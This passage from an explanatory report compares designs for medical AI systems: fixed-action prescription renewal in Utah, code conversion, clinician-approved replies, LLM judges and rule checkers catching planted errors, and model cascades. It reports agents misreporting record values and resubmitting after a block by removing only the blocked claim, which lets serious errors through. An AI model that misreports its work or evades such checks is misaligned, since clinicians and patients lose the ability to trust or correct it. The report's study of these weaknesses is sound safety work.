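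The strongest argument for combining the formats is that they are weak at different steps, so a product with only one would do at least one step badly. For the patient with abdominal pain, finding out about pregnancy or earlier operations takes a conversation, and no list covers everything the patient might mention. Deciding how soon the patient needs care means choosing among four actions, so a developer can count the errors and set a threshold. Explaining what to do on the way to hospital takes free text or a reply that a clinician wrote in advance.

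Even when a system's final answer is a fixed label, free text earlier in the conversation can harm the patient. For example, a patient who reads the whole conversation could overdose if it gives the wrong painkiller dose.

### Conversations that end in a fixed action

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot of an AI system from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions and can take only actions from a closed list. According to TechTarget, the system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. It cannot start a new drug, whatever the patient tells it. Stanford's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions and that physicians check the system's decisions at first.

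Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, the system would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of those recommendations. Some of the disagreements may be minor. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review.

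A short list of actions does not help if the system lacks the information to choose among them. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic's system cannot measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but a pharmacist can. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. Asking the system separately whether it has enough information could also help, although Jev raised many false alarms when You and colleagues tried this in triage.

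To allow the pilot, Utah waived legal requirements that would have kept AI from handling prescriptions, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only afterwards.

### Turning text into codes and forms

Some systems must convert a model's text into a standard diagnostic code. A generator could read the notes and suggest ten codes, and a decision model could choose among them. Du and colleagues found that Jev was more than 94% accurate on ICDproxy, a coding dataset that supplies the candidate codes. But if the generator's shortlist included the right code 95% of the time, the whole system would be right only about 89% of the time ($0.95 \times 0.94$).

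Converting text into a code can also remove the caveat that made the text safe. Suppose the generator writes that appendicitis is likely but that a doctor must rule out an ectopic pregnancy. The code for appendicitis omits both the doubt and the alternative diagnosis, and the next doctor may see only the code. Until someone confirms the diagnosis, a code for abdominal pain would be safer.

A program can easily check whether a code exists, but not whether it is correct. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) replaced the codes in 60 correct actions with other valid codes, such as one for a different test or drug. A rule-based checker accepted all 60.

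A developer can require the model to fill in a form instead of returning a single code. This makes the output easier for other software to use, but the model may not complete the form properly. In the MedQA comparison by Freyer and colleagues, GLM-5's accuracy rose from 89.71% on first attempts to 94.97% after failed or invalid responses were retried.

A form can include fields for caveats, but the AI system still has to fill them in correctly. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested six AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The agents prepared radiology documents in a simulated hospital system and had to enter each statement with its degree of certainty, time and sources. Even so, 30% of their 502 serious errors were about certainty or negation, such as recording that a scan had ruled out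 a blood clot in the lungs when the scan was an old one.

### Approved replies and written rules

Another option is to let patients write freely but answer them only with replies that clinicians have approved. A classifier picks the reply to each message, so the system cannot give a dose that no clinician has approved.

The classifier can still pick the wrong reply or fail to detect that none of the available replies fits. Tessa, for example, sent a cheerful message that would have been acceptable for another user to someone who had described self-hatred. ChatGPT Health had a suitable crisis banner but often failed to show it.

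A library of approved replies, like a list of treatments, grows quickly as more personal details affect the advice. If the right advice depends on five yes/no facts, such as whether the patient is pregnant or has kidney disease, one reply could need up to $2^5 = 32$ versions. Developers can keep the library small by sending unusual cases to a person, but then the system answers fewer questions itself.

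Written rules can reduce this work because clinicians do not have to write out every combination. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a safety check for mental health chatbots that uses clinician-written rules. The system extracts sixteen facts, and a named rule turns them into a decision. When someone disputes a decision, reviewers can trace the problem to a wrong fact, the rules themselves or someone's interpretation of the rules, which is harder to do with a language model's verdict.

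The rules depend on the system extracting the facts correctly. If it misses that a user has a suicide plan, even a sensible rule will return the wrong decision. The study did not establish that the check is clinically valid, because that would require clinicians to label the extracted facts.

### Decision models that check text

A decision model can check a generator's text by answering many small questions about it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, compared AI-generated radiology reports with reports that physicians had written about the same images:

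1. A small language model splits both reports into single findings, such as "left pleural effusion" (fluid around the left lung).
2. For each finding, Jev reads the whole of the other report and gives probabilities that the report supports the finding, contradicts it or does not address it.
3. A program adds up the probabilities that point to a discrepancy.

If $c_j$ are the findings in the generated report $C$, and $r_i$ those in the physician's report $R$, the score is

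$$E = \sum_j \big[p_{\text{contradicted}}(c_j, R) + p_{\text{not addressed}}(c_j, R)\big] + \sum_i p_{\text{not addressed}}(r_i, C).$$

Suppose the physician's report lists a left effusion, no collapsed lung and an enlarged heart, while the generated report contains only "no effusion" and "no collapsed lung". If Jev gives each answer with full confidence, wrongly ruling out the effusion adds 1 and omitting the enlarged heart adds 1, so $E = 2$. The check runs in both directions, so it can catch omissions as well as false statements.

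Huang and colleagues compared these scores with radiologists' error counts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.573 on a set of 100 reports and 0.398 on a set of 624. Counting the findings alone gave 0.288 and 0.261, because longer reports offer more chances for error. Jev's judgments therefore added useful information beyond this count, but the agreement was far from perfect.

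Jev did less well on clinically significant errors. In the set of 100, its tau for these errors was 0.346, compared with 0.491 for RadMatch, a more elaborate method that used a 27-billion-parameter language model. On 200 reports from the larger set, the figures were 0.259 for Jev and 0.485 for RadMatch. Jev's main advantage is its price of less than three cents per 100 pairs of reports, not counting the cost of splitting the reports into findings.

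Jev detected some types of changes well. At a cut-off of 0.5, it caught 91.9% of the changes that made a sentence deny a finding that was present. Its probabilities needed correction, however. Huang and colleagues fitted a correction on half of the studies, and it reduced the calibration error on the other half from 0.124 to 0.008.

This method suits developers comparing report generators, because they have a physician's report for each image. A hospital that uses a generator to write the report has no physician's report to compare it with. It could use a decision model to compare the generated text with earlier reports or the patient's record, but those may be outdated or wrong.

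Other safety checks may be harder. Du and colleagues tested models on finding errors in medical text, assessing risks in documents and choosing suitable drugs. Jev's two versions averaged 59.8% and 58.9% on these tasks, and the best of the 23 models, D3-27B, averaged 63.0%. A checker with that accuracy would be a weak safeguard on its own.

### Checkers that miss the same errors

A checker adds little safety if it misses the errors that the generator makes. Ghafouri planted errors in the work of agents in a simulated health record, making 416 faulty runs with one error each. Six language models judged whether each run was safe, and a rule-based program checked the same runs. With the agents' actions, the record's responses and the agents' reasoning all visible to the judges, the results included:

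| Planted error | Caught by the rules | Caught by most of the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check (38 runs) | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong unit (60) | 30% | 100% |
| Valid but wrong code (60) | 0% | 100% |
| Misreported value (60) | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types (416) | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the majority of judges caught 97%. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught about 96% ($1 - 0.29 \times 0.13$), so the two kinds of checker complemented each other well.

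Adding more judges of the same kind helped much less. Each judge caught 84% of the errors on average. If their misses had been independent, about 94% of the errors would have been caught by at least four of the six judges, but the actual figure was 87%. Ghafouri also measured how much more often a judge flagged a faulty run than the correct original. This difference was 0.81 for the best single judge and only about 0.85 for all six combined.

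The 97% probably overstates how well the combination would work in a hospital. Ghafouri used only correct runs that had passed the rule-based checker, so the results don't show how often the rules would flag good work. The judges did raise false alarms, and if 1% of real actions were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. Seeing the record's responses helped a lot, but adding the agent's reasoning made misreported values harder to catch. In a sample of 40 runs that judges had rated safe, they acknowledged in nine of their explanations that a reported value contradicted the record. A developer could therefore show the judge the record's responses but not the agent's reasoning, and use a fixed rule to block any answer that contradicts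 the record.

The agents in the radiology study faced a different problem, because some of the information they read was misleading. In one case, a letter from another hospital put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Eminovic and colleagues ran each agent with three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 runs:

| Protection | Runs with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% |
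| Permissions and fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, fixed rules and a language model as checker | 13.2% |

The two safeguards together removed about a third of the serious errors, although the effect of the rules alone could be due to chance. When the agents had misleading information, 17.4% of runs still ended in a serious error with both safeguards on. The agents had usually read the misleading document, and 58% of their wrong written statements cited it. The checker had access to the same documents, so a false statement that cited a source could look well supported to both the agents and the checker.

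Eminovic and colleagues replaced the original checker, Gemma-4-31B, with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for two of the agents and found no further reduction in errors. An independent source, such as the image itself or a call to the other hospital, might help more than a better model reading the same letter.

About two-thirds of the blocked actions would have been harmless. The agents could revise these actions, so the blocks did not noticeably reduce the number of tasks completed correctly, but in a hospital some of these blocks would take up a doctor's time. In 24% of the runs with at least one correct block, a serious error remained, sometimes because the agent removed only the blocked claim and resubmitted the rest.

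This experiment shows what checks can add to a system that writes its own statements. It did not include a system limited to a fixed list, so it does not show whether the combination is safer than a list alone.

### Passing hard cases to a stronger model

A system can also answer easy cases with a cheap decision model and send the rest to a stronger generator. Engineers call this a cascade. In the MedQA test by Freyer and colleagues, Jev gave 877 of its 1,273 answers a probability of at least 0.90, and 862 of those were right. The other 396 questions would go to the second model. If that model gets a share $a$ of them right, the accuracy of the whole system is

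$$\frac{862 + 396a}{1273}.$$

With an assumed $a$ of 90%, the system gets about 1,218 answers right, or 95.7%. The result depends heavily on that assumption:

| Second model's accuracy on the 396 questions | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|
| 80% | 92.6% |
| 85% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 95.7% |
| 95% | 97.3% |
| 100% | 98.8% |

Even with a perfect second model, the system's accuracy could not exceed 98.8%, because the second model would never receive the 15 questions that Jev got wrong with high confidence.

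GPT-6.1 Sol alone got 96.86% of the questions right, with 40 errors. The combined system would match that if the second model got about 93.7% of the hard questions right. If GPT-6.1 Sol is the second model, the worst case is that all 40 of its errors are among the 396 hard questions. It would then get 89.9% of those right, and the system would get 95.7% right overall. The assumed 90% is therefore close to the worst case for this pair.

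The pair would beat GPT-6.1 Sol alone only if GPT-6.1 Sol made more than 15 errors on the 877 questions that Jev kept. Freyer and colleagues published their results question by question, so anyone could check this. Without that check, the safest assumption is that the cascade's benefit lies in cost and speed:

| System | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, then GPT-6.1 Sol | at least 95.7% | about $0.29 | 0.3 s for 69% of questions, 2.8 s for the rest |
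| GPT-6.1 Sol alone, low reasoning | 96.86% | $0.86 | 2.5 s |
| GPT-6 Luna alone, high reasoning | 95.21% | $0.11 | 2.5 s |

The cascade costs about a third as much as GPT-6.1 Sol alone, or slightly more if hard questions need longer reasoning. But GPT-6 Luna with high reasoning costs less than half as much as the cascade and is at most about half a point less accurate than the cascade's worst case. A developer who mainly wants to save money could use a cheaper generator instead. The cascade makes more sense when most answers have to arrive in a fraction of a second.

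*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains why a cascade can be more accurate than either of its models. In its example, each model is right half the time. A perfect checker keeps the cheap model's right answers and sends only its wrong ones to the other model, which corrects half of them, so the cascade answers 75% of questions correctly. The MedQA example uses Jev's own confidence, which is imperfect, instead of a perfect checker.

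*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades, in which a small model passes some cases to a large one, on grading in education. According to the paper, a cascade helps only if the cases passed to the large model are harder and the large model does better on them. All three pairs of models met both conditions, but the benefits varied. The Claude pair passed only 7% of cases to the large model and came close to that model's accuracy. The Gemini pair cut costs by 81% but did not close the accuracy gap with its large model.

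This design works poorly for difficult diagnoses. *Jev in Medicine* reports that few of Jev's answers on DiagnosisArena passed the same cut-off, and nearly a quarter of those were wrong. A hospital would therefore pay to use the stronger model for most cases and still could not rely on the answers it accepted from Jev.

### People who review the result

Many combined systems rely on a person to catch what the models miss, but people cannot read everything. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) mentions one company whose software drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. Models now evaluate some of this text instead, but replacing a panel of experts with one model changed which text was preferred in 41.7% of comparisons.

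A reviewer may also trust a text too much because another model has approved it. Suppose 5% of a generator's texts contain a serious error, and the checking model never flags a good text. If it catches 80% of the errors, about 1% of the approved texts are still wrong. If it catches only 35%, as most of Ghafouri's judges did with misreported values, about 3.3% are wrong. The doctor sees the same mark of approval in both cases, and may take it as a second opinion even if both models relied on the same mistaken letter.

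For this reason, the 91% agreement in Utah is hard to interpret. The system's recommendations may have been good, or the physicians may sometimes have accepted a recommendation they would not have made themselves. Asking some physicians to decide before they see the system's answer would help distinguish these explanations.

AI Consult combines the two formats by giving a coloured label with a written reason. Clinical officers in Kenya often ignored good advice in its red alerts. The Kenyan studies compared care with the tool to care without it, so they cannot show whether the label and the text work better together than either would alone.

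Hospitals could test their reviewers the way Ghafouri tested the judges, by planting known errors in simulated cases. They could then measure how many planted errors doctors catch when shown the label, the text or both, and whether a checker's approval makes doctors miss more errors.
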